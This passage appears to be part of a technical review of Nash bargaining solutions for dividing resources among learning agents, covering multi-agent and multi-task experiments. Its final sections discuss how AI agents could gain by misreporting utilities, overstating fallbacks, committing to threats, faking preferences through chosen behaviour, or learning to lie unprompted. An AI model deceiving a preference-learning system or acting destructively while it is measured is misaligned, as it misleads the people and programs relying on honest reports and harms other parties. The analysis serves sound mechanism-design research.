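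When agents learned to escape, the same three pulled the lever in every episode. Those three lost 1 each, and the other two earned 10 each. This outcome scores 6.96 under the formula, compared with 5.00 if nobody acts, so it looks like an improvement even though three of the five agents are worse off. With disagreement utilities of 0, the Nash solution would exclude it.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried giving each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns in past episodes and reducing the rewards of agents that had been ahead. In the version they selected by Nash welfare, the agents shared the lever. The group's total return fell from 17 to about 13, but the poorest agent's average rose from −1 to 1.27. Three agents would have refused the earlier arrangement and all five could accept this one, yet the Nash score rose only from 6.96 to 7.50.

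### Choosing by Nash welfare in Clean Up

In Clean Up, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns no reward. Mohamed and colleagues tested 108 combinations of learning method and settings with five agents, using three training runs for each combination. They chose one combination by total return and another by Nash welfare, favouring consistent results in both cases, then trained each in eight new runs.

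| Five agents in Clean Up | Total apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by total return | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Chosen by Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |
| Independent learners | 248 | 37 | 5 |

The two chosen groups harvested almost the same number of apples but divided them very differently. The two poorest agents in each group did 86 percent of the cleaning when the group was chosen by total return and 51 percent when it was chosen by Nash welfare. An equal share would be 40 percent.

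Much of this contrast arises because the first group of agents saw everyone's true rewards and weighed them against their own, while the second was inequity-averse and relied on its own estimates. Mohamed and colleagues chose settings separately for each of 21 learning methods, and choosing by total return or by Nash welfare gave the same setting for 16 of them. The two measures gave different settings for the method in the table's first row, but the setting chosen by Nash welfare also left one agent with nothing in the new runs.

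The constant in the formula matters most when an agent gets nothing. If four agents each eat 380 apples and the fifth eats none, the plain geometric mean is 0. Adding the extra 1 raises the score to about 115, and adding an offset of 5 as well would raise it to about 167. But the table's comparison doesn't depend on the constant. Independent learners averaged about 50 apples each, so using them as the baseline would rule out the first group, whose poorest agent got 5, and keep the second.

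With seven agents, the disagreement point can change which group is better. A group of benevolent agents had a Nash welfare of 199, and its poorest agent got 34 apples. A group of inequity-averse agents had a Nash welfare of 151, and its poorest agent got 116 apples, so the study's formula ranks the benevolent group higher. But independent learners averaged 45 apples each. The poorest benevolent agent would therefore have been better off on average without cooperation, and the Nash solution would choose the inequity-averse group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the independent learners' average runs from 17 to 72 apples. At 17, the benevolent group ranks higher again, so eight training runs don't determine the disagreement point precisely enough to choose between the two groups.

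### Equal and poor in Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest has seven agents and apples that regrow only near other apples, so agents must leave some uneaten. Mohamed and colleagues report that choosing settings by Nash welfare in this environment sometimes made agents equal by making them less productive. For one method, choosing settings by total return gave a harvest of 280 apples and a Nash welfare of 19. Choosing them by Nash welfare raised the welfare to 30 but cut the harvest to 214 apples, close to the 211 that independent learners collected.

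The zero baseline explains much of this failure. Independent learners already average 30 apples each, and a zero baseline counts all 30 as a gain. If the disagreement utility were 30, a harvest of 214 would leave almost no surplus, and dividing the harvest equally would score close to zero.

Mohamed and colleagues also found a problem that a better baseline wouldn't solve. The highest Nash welfare in this game, 42, came from a control group whose agents ignored one another and differed from independent learners mainly in the scale of their own rewards. This was also the only group whose poorest agent, with 31 apples on average, ended above the independent learners' average. Mohamed and colleagues therefore don't treat high Nash welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation, and they always read it alongside the total and lowest returns.

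### Why the fallback is hard to learn

A system that usually reaches agreement produces little data on what happens without one. Its designer could switch agreements off in some episodes and measure the results. If each agent's return in such episodes has a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 episodes give each disagreement utility a standard error of 0.02. By the half-size rule, the standard error of a linear split is about 0.014 if the two estimates are independent. Running these episodes is easy in a simulator but may be disruptive for delivery robots, which would have to get in each other's way 100 times. The agents also keep learning, so the measurements can go out of date.

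An agent's fallback also depends on how the others would behave. In Commons Harvest, agents can fire a beam that reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Independent learners averaged 30 apples each, with very little variation between runs. Inequity-averse agents that saw everyone's true rewards averaged a return of about −276 each, with enormous variation, because they sometimes fired at one another. Without an agreement, the agents' returns could therefore be close to either figure, depending on how they react to falling behind.

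With more than two agents, an agent's fallback also depends on whether the others keep cooperating when it refuses. In Clean Up, an agent that refuses to clean can still eat the apples that grow because the others clean. Its fallback may then be higher than anything a fair agreement would give it. Independent training measures payoffs when nobody cooperates, so it doesn't capture this fallback.

### Fallbacks as threats

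Agents may also choose what happens if talks fail. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash analysed a negotiation in which both players first commit to threats and then each demand a level of utility. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, they must carry out their threats. The threats determine the disagreement point, and the players settle on the Nash solution relative to it.

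In the linear division, agent 1 gets (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2, so lowering agent 2's disagreement utility by 0.1 helps agent 1 as much as raising its own by 0.1. A threat can therefore benefit the agent that makes it, even if carrying it out would hurt that agent. If both agents would get nothing without an agreement, a threat that would lower agent 1's utility by 0.1 and agent 2's by 0.3 raises agent 1's share from 0.5 to 0.6.

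The beam in Commons Harvest would be a powerful threat of this kind. Suppose two agents could divide 100 apples however they liked, and only agent 1 could commit to firing once if talks failed. The disagreement utilities would be −1 for agent 1 and −50 for agent 2, and agent 1 would get 74.5 apples. If both agents could make the same threat, they would split the apples equally, but failing to agree would leave each with a utility of −51.

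Nash had to assume that players carry out their threats, because an agent has no selfish reason to do so once talks have failed. Trained agents may meet this assumption more easily than people do, since their policies can already include punishment, as they did in the concert game that Stastny and colleagues studied. A designer who wants to predict a deal between two companies' agents may therefore need to include threats in the disagreement point. In a program that divides a household's food, including threats would give more to whoever could do the most harm. Leaving threats out of the formula doesn't always prevent this. If the designer measures fallbacks by letting talks fail, and the agents learn how the measurements affect later divisions, each agent has a reason to behave more destructively while it is being measured.

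## How far allocations move in experiments with learning systems

In the one-dimensional example, squaring agent 1's cost moved the Nash solution from 0.50 to about 0.60. Researchers have applied similar transformations to larger problems, but mostly to show that a new method is robust to them, so they have compared methods more carefully than they have measured how far the Nash solution moves.

### Ten agents in a plane

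Gupta and colleagues placed ten agents in a 10-by-10 square. The odd-numbered agents form one group and the even-numbered agents form the other. Each agent's goal is to be near the centre, about 0.55 from members of its own group and about 2.75 from members of the other. The joint decision sets all ten positions, and every agent has a cost of 0 if they reach no agreement.

Gupta and colleagues solved this problem with the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and DiBS, which uses only each agent's preferred direction and its distance from its favourite outcome. They then solved it again with each odd agent's cost ℓ replaced by its signed square, sign(ℓ) × ℓ². With the original costs, all three rules reached similar compromises, though the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions kept each group slightly closer together and DiBS kept agents slightly closer to the centre. After the transformation,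 they report, DiBS still gave a fair outcome, but the other two solutions changed completely and favoured the odd agents. They show this only in plots and give no numerical measure of unfairness, so we can't tell how much the even agents lost.

Everywhere in the square, each agent's original cost lies between about −15 and −9.3, so its surplus s is positive and the signed square turns s into s². The disagreement cost is unchanged because the signed square of 0 is 0. In the Nash problem, squaring the odd agents' surpluses doubles their bargaining weights, so a designer who knew about the distortion could reverse it by halving those weights. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, if the even agents get 81 percent of their largest possible surplus, the odd agents get 90 percent, because 0.9² = 0.81.

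The formation may have changed so much partly because the Nash procedure reached a different local optimum after the weights were doubled. The costs aren't convex, so the procedure can stop at a formation that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Gupta and colleagues also approximated the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, using an objective that penalizes unequal improvements but still allows them. The DiBS result is mainly a check on the code, since the transformation doesn't change any of the method's inputs.

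### Choosing a portfolio from comparisons

In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested whether DiBS still works when a mediator has to estimate each agent's preferred direction from yes-or-no answers. Ten simulated investors share a fund and must agree on how to divide it among 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks. Each investor weighs risk against expected return and estimates both from a different period of past prices, from five days to eight years long. For each number of stocks, the researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran DiBS with exact directions and with estimated ones.

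The error is the distance between the estimated and exact results, divided by the distance from the starting portfolio to the exact result. An error of 1 means the estimated version ended as far from the exact result as it began. The median error stayed below 1 even when the mediator asked far fewer questions per step than there were stocks, and it fell as the mediator asked more.

That standard is easy to meet. The procedure can take 1,000 steps, so an investor might answer 1,000 questions at the lowest setting and 10 million at the highest. Answering that many questions is easy for a program but hard for a person. The experiment includes no transformed costs and no Nash solution, so it doesn't show how far an allocation moves.

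### Two losses and a fourth power

Murthy and colleagues released their study of multi-task learning in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026. One of its tests uses two losses that depend on the same two parameters and have steep valleys, which make it easy for one loss to dominate training. Murthy and colleagues replaced the first loss with its signed fourth power and ran each method from several starting points.

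DiBS-MTL, the version of DiBS for neural networks, reached the same efficient points before and after the change. Nash-MTL, a plain sum of the losses and three other methods shifted towards the first loss, and some of them no longer reached an efficient point. These results also appear only as plots.

The result for Nash-MTL is surprising because the method solves a new bargaining problem at every small step, so any smooth transformation with a positive slope should not affect the outcome. Murthy and colleagues point out that non-affine transformations can change the Nash solution, but that doesn't explain a change here.

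The numerical solver is a more likely cause. The first loss can fall to about −20, where the signed fourth power has a slope of 32,000. At a loss of 0.1, the slope is 0.004. A program that solves the Nash equations approximately could easily fail to account for one gradient when the other is thousands of times longer. If so, the plots show that the solver failed to compute the Nash solution, not that the solution changed.

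The test also doesn't show how either method divides gains. At an efficient point, the two gradients point in opposite directions. DiBS-MTL scales them to the same length, so they cancel and the method stops. Nash-MTL stops there too, because no small step helps both tasks. Each method therefore stays at the first efficient point it reaches, which depends partly on where it started.

### Ten robot tasks and one policy

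Murthy and colleagues' larger test uses Meta-World MT10, a benchmark of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window or inserting a peg. One policy network learns all ten. In each transformed run, they changed the reward for a single task. They recorded the fraction of all ten tasks that the policy completed at its best evaluation, averaged over ten training runs.

The comparison included uncertainty weighting as well as Nash-MTL and the plain sum. Uncertainty weighting adjusts each task's weight using an estimate of that task's uncertainty. FAMO and CAGrad try to help whichever task is improving least, and FairGrad treats training as a fair resource allocation problem.

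| Method | No reward changed | Reach: sign(r) × r⁴ | Window open: eʳ | Peg insert: (5 + r)⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MTL | 0.97 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| FairGrad | 0.95 | 0.29 | Diverged | Diverged |
| CAGrad | 0.95 | 0.69 | Diverged | Diverged |
| FAMO | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| DiBS-MTL, one step | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Plain sum | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.83 | 0.65 | Diverged | 0.42 |

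Nash-MTL did best with the original rewards but has no score in any transformed setting, because its training became unstable and the simulator repeatedly reported errors. This is a serious practical failure, but it doesn't measure a change in allocation. Even for the methods that finished, the average doesn't show whether the transformed task gained at the expense of the others. It does show that changing one task's reward hurt other tasks too, because the plain-sum method then completed only about two tasks out of ten.

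DiBS-MTL was the most robust, but it wasn't fully invariant. Its score fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when the peg reward changed. Transforming individual rewards can change which policy has the highest return, as clipping can, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the transformation may not even preserve the order of the losses the network minimizes.

The transformations changed the size of the rewards as well as their shape. Under (5 + r)⁴, a reward of 0 becomes 625 and a reward of 1 becomes 1,296. The affine transformation 671r + 625 would give the same two values. A run with it would have shown how much of the damage came from size alone, but Murthy and colleagues report no such run.

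Nash-MTL may also have had trouble without any transformation. On QM9, a benchmark for predicting eleven properties of molecules, its errors were within 3 percent of the plain sum's on every property. The Nash solution doesn't depend on units and the sum does, so the program may not have found the Nash weights. Compared with networks trained on one property each, Nash-MTL performed 165 percent worse on average, the sum 167 percent worse and one-step DiBS-MTL 72 percent worse. On NYU-v2, a set of indoor images, Nash-MTL and one-step DiBS-MTL were almost tied, both about 4 percent better than single-task training.

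Tasks that share a network are a limited substitute for separate agents. A task can't refuse an agreement, learn its own policy or respond to what another task does. Its disagreement point is the network before the latest step, which is not much like what a company would earn without a deal. The tasks in MT10 also conflict little, since one policy can complete 97 percent of them, whereas an agent dividing an hour of computing time with another can gain a minute only if the other loses one. The benchmark is good evidence about which training methods still work when rewards are badly scaled, but weak evidence about divisions between agents with opposed interests.

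### Warehouses with different penalty scales

Alamdari and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a conflict between agents. A single policy monitors five warehouses but can visit only one at a time. An unmonitored warehouse can go from normal to risky, and then to an incident. Each agent is penalized for incidents in certain warehouses.

The penalties range from 100 to 250, depending on the warehouse, before they are multiplied by a random factor for each agent. With ten agents, the factors run from 0.25 to 10, so one agent's penalties can be 40 times another's. The factor is almost a change of unit, because the only thing it leaves unscaled is the cost of a visit, which is always 1, while the smallest penalty is 25.

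Alamdari and colleagues compared six rules. The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of returns, and the egalitarian rule maximizes the lowest return, then the second lowest, and so on. The other four, max-quantile fairness, Borda count and two approval rules, rank policies by volume. The approval rules maximize the number of agents for whom the policy ranks above 80 or 90 percent of all policies. To rank policies, they estimated each agent's distribution of returns from 500,000 random policies.

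The table gives averages over ten randomly generated cases. Both measures use returns scaled from 0 to 1 for each agent. A Gini index of 0 means all agents have the same scaled return.

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
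| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

When five agents each cared about a different warehouse, the utilitarian rule almost ignored one of them and achieved less than a tenth of max-quantile's Nash welfare. When ten agents cared about random sets of warehouses, the gap was much smaller, probably because helping one agent often helped others.

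Alamdari and colleagues attribute the poor results of the utilitarian and egalitarian rules to the agents' different scales. This is plausible, but they didn't run the same cases with equal scales, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the scales from the differences between the rules. Adding up the returns after rescaling them, as Dhillon and Mertens propose, would have been a useful comparison.

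They also used Nash welfare only to score policies, not to choose them. A rule that maximized it would have scored at least 0.536 with five agents and 0.680 with ten, because it would have matched or beaten the other rules in every case. Changing the unit of an agent's returns wouldn't have changed the policy this rule chose. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding up or comparing raw returns, not against the Nash product with a worst-policy baseline.

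### When the learner depends on units

Even if the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, the program that learns to carry it out may. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, tested whether agents that already cooperate keep doing so when training continues with larger or smaller rewards. They multiplied every agent's rewards by the same factor, between 0.25 and 4, which doesn't change the agents' best responses, the game's equilibria, or even which outcome has the largest sum of utilities.

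In the trading game MinEx, each of two agents is better at producing one of two goods, so both gain by specializing and exchanging. In one version, each agent earns 84 percent more per round by doing so than by working alone. If working alone is the disagreement outcome, multiplying all rewards by 4 does not change the Nash solution.

Each agent's program has an actor, which chooses actions, and usually a critic, which predicts returns. If the two share part of a network, training the critic also changes the actor. Larger rewards give the critic larger returns to predict, which changes its gradients. Hao and colleagues compared three designs that started from the same cooperative actors. The first let the critic's gradients change the shared part of the network, the second blocked them, and the third had no critic.

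The researchers regularly tested each policy using the original rewards, and counted cooperation as lost after five failed tests in a row. The table shows how many runs lost cooperation. The last column is for a second game, CleanUp-lite, a small two-agent version of Clean Up.

| Reward factor | MinEx, shared (of 60) | MinEx, blocked (of 60) | MinEx, no critic (of 60) | CleanUp-lite, shared (of 20) |
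|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

In CleanUp-lite, no run lost cooperation under the two designs other than the shared one. Hao and colleagues also repeated the game, starting from the original actors and from four slightly altered versions of them. With a factor of 4, 19 of 25 runs lost cooperation under the shared design, and none did under the other two.

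Blocking the critic's gradients doesn't always solve the problem. The MinEx results in the table come from Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step using past gradients, and the CleanUp-lite results come from plain gradient descent. When Hao and colleagues swapped the optimizers, agents kept cooperating in all the MinEx runs and stopped cooperating in all the CleanUp-lite runs, whatever the reward factor and even without a critic. Both games are small, and no agent in them maximizes a Nash product. Still, the experiment shows that changing the unit of every reward could stop agents from carrying out an agreement that is still the right one.

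Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*, construct learning rules that avoid this dependence. In their rule for two-player zero-sum games, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(η × the action's total past payoff, with the latest payoff counted twice)

The learning rate η is inversely proportional to a running measure of how much payoffs have changed from round to round. If all payoffs triple, the totals triple and η falls to a third, so the players make exactly the same choices. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the players' average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. The error is at most proportional to the range of payoffs times log m, divided by T, where m is the number of actions available to the player who has more. They also give a rule for games with more players and partly shared interests.

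This invariance is weaker than Nash's axiom because it holds only when everyone's payoffs are multiplied by the same factor. Each player's learning rate depends on changes in both players' payoffs, so tripling only one player's payoffs would alter how both learn. The learning rules apply to games with a fixed list of actions, not to neural networks, and they lead to equilibria rather than bargaining solutions.

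### How closely the transformations resemble learned rewards

Murthy and colleagues say that their reward transformations were "arbitrarily selected". To compare these transformations with a learned score, we apply each one to agent 1's utility in the computing-hour example. We assume that agent 2's utility is linear, that the disagreement utility changes along with agent 1's utility, and that the agents can't agree to a lottery. The last row of the table shows the score a Bradley–Terry model learned from an agent that had trouble telling large amounts apart.

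| Agent 1's utility for a share x | Agent 1's share under Nash | Utility gap between nothing and the whole hour |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 1 |
| x² | 0.67 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 0.80 | 1 |
| eˣ | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| (5 + x)⁴ | 0.54 | 671 |
| ln(1 + 9x) | 0.35 | 2.3 |

The transformation in the peg task makes the utility gap 671 times as large but barely changes the division. This is another reason to suspect that size, not shape, caused much of the trouble in MT10. The real rewards may cover a wider range than 0 to 1, in which case the change of shape would matter more.

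The tested transformations all give agent 1 a larger share because they stretch differences between high values. The learned score, clipping and squashing compress those differences, so an agent whose reward model has one of these distortions would usually get a smaller share. The effects may still be similar in size. Squaring a surplus doubles an agent's bargaining weight, while the learned score multiplies it by about 0.53 at the solution. But that score comes from an invented pattern of mistakes, and a real reward model could distort utility more or less.

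The experiments also distort only some of the utilities, those of the odd-numbered agents in one case and those of a single task in the other. If engineers fit every agent's reward model in the same way, the distortions may be similar and partly cancel out, as they did when both agents in the computing-hour example had square-root utilities. Distorting only some of the utilities helps expose a weakness, but it may exaggerate how far allocations would move in practice.

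Zhong and colleagues came closer to the practical case in a simulation with 24 parties, where they fitted reward models to comparisons and then measured Nash welfare. However, they tested only sampling error. Measuring directly how far allocations move would require people's actual comparisons and their choices between gambles that include the outcome if no agreement is reached. Researchers could then calculate one Nash division from reward models fitted to the comparisons and another from the gambles, and report the difference in hours or money.

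## Whether an agent gains by misreporting its utility

The Nash division depends on the utility function's shape and zero point, so whoever supplies the function can try to gain by distorting either one. Gupta and colleagues list deliberate exaggeration among the sources of non-affine transformations.

Under the exact Nash solution, an agent gains nothing by changing only the unit in which it reports its utility. Under a rule that maximizes the sum of utilities, agent 1 could get the whole computing hour by doubling every number it reports, because the reported sum, 2x + (1 − x), is highest when agent 1's share x is 1.

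### Claiming to be risk-neutral

Suppose a program uses the Nash solution to divide a single good between two agents and accepts only concave utility functions, so an agent can claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral but not risk-seeking. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that each agent's best report is then a linear utility function, whatever the other agent reports. The Nash solution gives an agent a smaller share the more risk-averse it appears, so both agents claim to be risk-neutral and split the good equally, regardless of their true attitudes to risk.

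In the computing-hour example, the square-root agent gets a third of the hour if it reports honestly and half if it claims to be risk-neutral. Its risk-neutral opponent cannot counter this by misreporting, because its true utility is already linear. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, objects that the outcome favours whichever agent could misreport its utility more.

Reporting a linear utility also guarantees an agent at least half the hour on average, whatever the other agent reports, if the two can agree to lotteries and disagreement is worth zero to both. Under these conditions, the Nash solution gives each agent at least half of the highest utility it reported, which for a linear report means half the hour on average. If agent 2 had less than half of its highest utility, adding a small chance of giving it everything would raise its utility by a larger percentage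 than it lowered agent 1's, so the product of their utilities would rise.

This is a problem for the view that attitudes to risk should affect the division. If agents choose their own reports, the program has no information about who is cautious, and it divides the hour as it would if it ignored risk.

### Several goods

With several goods, an agent can also lie about which goods it wants. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, notes that in this case no single report is best against every opponent. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studies the equilibria of this reporting game, in which each agent submits a concave utility function and a rule for breaking ties.

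Sobel compared the equilibrium outcomes of the reporting game with those of a market in which both agents have equal incomes. Each agent starts with half of every good and trades at prices that balance supply and demand, and neither can ask for more of a good than exists. Sobel proved that any allocation this market could reach under the agents' true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game. The result holds for both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

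For example, suppose two agents divide an hour of computing time and a terabyte of storage. Agent 1's utility is c^(3/4) × s^(1/4), where c and s are an agent's shares of computing time and storage. Agent 2 cares more about storage and is cautious, so its utility is the square root of c^(1/4) × s^(3/4). If both report honestly, the Nash solution gives agent 1 about 86 percent of the computing time and 40 percent of the storage. In the market, the two goods have equal prices, and agent 1 buys 75 percent of the computing time and 25 percent of the storage.

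The agents can reach the market outcome by both reporting the utility c + s. Agent 2's report guarantees it half of the total, so agent 1's two shares can't add up to more than 1, whatever agent 1 reports. Agent 1's best bundle within that limit is the one it would have bought in the market. The same reasoning applies to agent 2. Agent 2 again loses nothing by being cautious, because the market outcome depends only on which bundles each agent prefers.

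The two reports are identical, however, so they don't show who wants more storage, and the tie-breaking proposals have to settle that. Kıbrıs also warns that misreporting can lead to inefficient outcomes. For two agents dividing private goods, a designer can prevent this by accepting only linear reports, because every equilibrium in such reports is a market outcome. Kıbrıs extends this result to any number of agents, provided each prefers having some of every good to going without one.

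### Claiming to like risk

Gómez argues that an agent willing to lie has no reason to stop at claiming to be risk-neutral. Against a linear opponent, a risk-neutral agent 1 that reports the utility x² gets two thirds of the hour if the program considers only sure divisions. The gain disappears if the agents can also agree to lotteries, as it did for the agent that really liked risk. Lotteries over who gets the whole hour make the frontier of reported utilities a straight line, so the Nash solution is a fair coin toss and agent 1's expected share is a half.

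The table shows agent 1's expected share for three reports against two opponents.

| Agent 1 reports | Linear opponent, sure divisions only | Linear opponent, lotteries allowed | Square-root opponent, sure divisions only | Square-root opponent, lotteries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (honest) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| x^1.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x² | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

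Lotteries therefore fully protect an opponent with linear utility but only partly protect a cautious one. A cautious opponent with square-root utility is guaranteed half of its highest utility, which it gets from a quarter of the hour, so agent 1 can raise its share to as much as three quarters. If agent 1 exaggerates further and reports x², the Nash solution becomes a lottery that gives it eight ninths of the hour with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. Its expected share is no better than if it had been honest.

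Gómez analyses a simpler rule that tosses a coin for everything whenever the set of reported utilities isn't convex. Under this rule, the reporting game has many equilibria. A sure, efficient division can result if both agents like it at least as much as the coin toss. In this example, those divisions give the square-root agent between a quarter and a half of the hour. An agent that can commit to its report first can choose its preferred division in this range.

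A learning system with stochastic policies usually resembles the case with lotteries because its set of attainable returns is convex. The set is convex because expected returns are linear on the polytope of policies that Alamdari and colleagues describe. If agent 1 reports a reward of x² for a share x, the system can respond by giving the whole hour to one agent, chosen at random.

The protection that lotteries provide depends on when the exaggeration occurs. If the program calculates each agent's expected return from its true utility and then squares agent 1's, agent 1 gets two thirds even with stochastic policies, because squaring doubles its bargaining weight. A system that must choose one fixed plan, as in the formation task with exaggerated costs, also lacks this protection.

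### Overstating the fallback

An agent can also overstate how well it would do without an agreement. When two agents have linear utilities, the liar's share grows by half of the overstatement, as long as the program still finds an agreement. If agent 2 honestly reports a disagreement utility of 0 and agent 1 claims 0.9, agent 1 gets 95 percent of the hour.

If both agents do this, their claims may add up to more than 1, and the program then finds no agreement. If the claims add up to exactly 1, neither agent can gain by changing its claim, so almost any division can be an equilibrium.

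An agent that doesn't know the other's claim must weigh a better share against the risk of no deal. Suppose agent 1 would get nothing without a deal, and it thinks agent 2's claim is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If agent 1 reports honestly, its expected share is 1/4. Its best lie is to claim that it would get 1/3 without a deal, which raises its expected share to 1/3 but causes one negotiation in three to fail.

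A designer can remove this option by observing what each agent would physically have without a deal and calculating its value from the reported utility function, as Kıbrıs does. But then an agent may profit from pretending to be risk-averse. When the agents bargained over an indivisible hour and each had a quarter hour as the fallback, square-root utility raised agent 2's chance of getting the hour from 50 to 62.5 percent. A risk-neutral agent 2 can get the same increase by reporting square-root utility. It can raise its chance to 75 percent by reporting y raised to the power 0.21, which leaves agent 1 no better off than without an agreement. Crawford and Varian's advice to look risk-neutral would be wrong here, because the agreement is a gamble and the fallback is certain.

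### Configuring one's own agent

When a person or company uses a learning agent, the report often consists of the settings they give it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* whether users should tell their own agents the truth. In their model, each user enters parameters into an agent, and the agents then play a game repeatedly using regret-minimizing algorithms, which do nearly as well over time as the best single action they could have repeated.

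In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each firm's true cost per unit is 1/2. Each user reports a cost to its agent, and the agents learn to play the equilibrium for the reported costs.

| Cost told to each agent | Quantities | True profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.028 and 0.028 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
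| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.020 and 0.020 |

If only firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces more than it should, but the other agent responds by producing less, and firm 1 earns more than it would by being honest. If both firms choose their most profitable lies, both earn less than if they had been honest. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, however, misreporting leaves both users better off than honest reports would.

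A designer might use this kind of independent play to measure the disagreement point, although these agents don't bargain and nothing in the model maximizes a Nash product. Suppose the two firms could instead form a joint venture, earn the monopoly profit of 1/16 and divide it as they like. If both agents are honest, their disagreement payoffs are equal, and so are their shares of the profit.

Now suppose firm 1 tells its agent that its cost is 1/4. Firm 1's profit without agreement stays at 1/36, but firm 2's falls from 1/36 to 1/144. The Nash solution then gives firm 1 two thirds of the joint profit. The aggressive agent works as a threat, and the designer would see only accurate measurements of each firm's profit.

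In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and people who bid for themselves do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan's companion study of auctions shows that users of regret-minimizing agents nevertheless have an incentive to misstate that value to their agents. A rule that makes truthful reporting optimal for people who act for themselves may therefore not do so when learning agents act for them.

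### Faking preferences through behaviour

An agent can still gain by lying when a bargaining rule uses only rankings. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that every reasonable rule of the kind they study can be manipulated, as a well-known theorem shows for ordinary elections. An agent can't change the DiBS result by distorting its utility function in a way that preserves its ranking, but it can by misreporting its favourite outcome. Suppose two agents choose a point on a line and their favourites are 0.3 and 1. DiBS settles at 0.65. If the first agent claims that its favourite is 0, the result moves to 0.5, which is closer to its true favourite.

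Alamdari and colleagues argue that manipulation would be difficult if a program inferred rewards from behaviour. An agent would have to act so that the program learned a reward whose ranking of policies, combined with the other agents' rankings, led to a better result for that agent. The argument is plausible for their rules, though they didn't test it. It is weaker for the Nash solution, because an agent dividing a single good can often benefit just by looking less cautious, without knowing anything about the others.

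The stronger obstacle is that pretending can require sacrifices. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models this in a setting where a regulator offers people incentives to choose a sustainable option and infers their preferences from their choices. A person can imitate someone with different preferences to influence later offers, but must make some choices they don't like.

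The same trade-off applies to the square-root agent. To look risk-neutral, it might have to turn down a certain half hour for a 60 percent chance of the whole hour, which lowers its expected utility by 0.107. If the program then treats it as risk-neutral, its share of a later division rises from a third to a half, which raises its utility by 0.130. For a single division, the agent therefore gains by making one such choice but not two. If the program will use the learned utility for ten divisions, the agent could make up to twelve false choices and still gain.

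An agent loses nothing by faking its answers to hypothetical questions. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model learns agent 1's utility from its comparisons of sure shares. Agent 1 could choose the whole hour over half an hour 90 percent of the time, but half an hour over nothing only 68 percent of the time. These answers fit a score of about 3x². If the program considers only sure divisions, that score would win agent 1 two thirds of the hour against an opponent with linear utility. Checking agent 1's ranking of the shares wouldn't expose the lie, because it still picks the larger share more often than not in every comparison.

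### A matching algorithm that rewarded large numbers

Changing the unit of an agent's utility doesn't affect the exact Nash solution, but it can affect the result of the first version of Aldridge's matching algorithm, where doubling one agent's report could reduce the Nash product to zero. Each agent reports how much it values each feature of the objects, and the algorithm combines these values into one score. It then sorts the agents and objects by score and pairs them in order. Aldridge doesn't show that the agent with the doubled report gained, but an agent could gain this way. If two agents with positive scores both want the highest-scoring object, the one with the higher score gets it, and doubling every number in a report doubles the agent's score.

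Scaling every report to the same length removes this opportunity, but agents can still gain by changing the relative sizes of the numbers they report. In Aldridge's two-agent example, both agents prefer object 2. If agent 1 reports honestly, it gets object 1, which it values at 6.04. If it overstates how much it cares about one feature, it lowers its score and gets object 2, which it values at 6.38. The value of agent 2's object falls from about 6.4 to 4.8, a much larger loss than agent 1's gain.

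Aldridge also simulated ten AI shopping agents competing for ten pairs of headphones. An honest agent representing a student on a tight budget ended up 9.6 below its disagreement utility. A random search over 200,000 reports found one that would have left it 24.1 above that level. The search held the other agents' reports fixed and could check the result of each lie, which a real shopper might not be able to do. But an agent that takes part in many such sales could learn from the results which reports raise its utility, without anyone telling it to lie.
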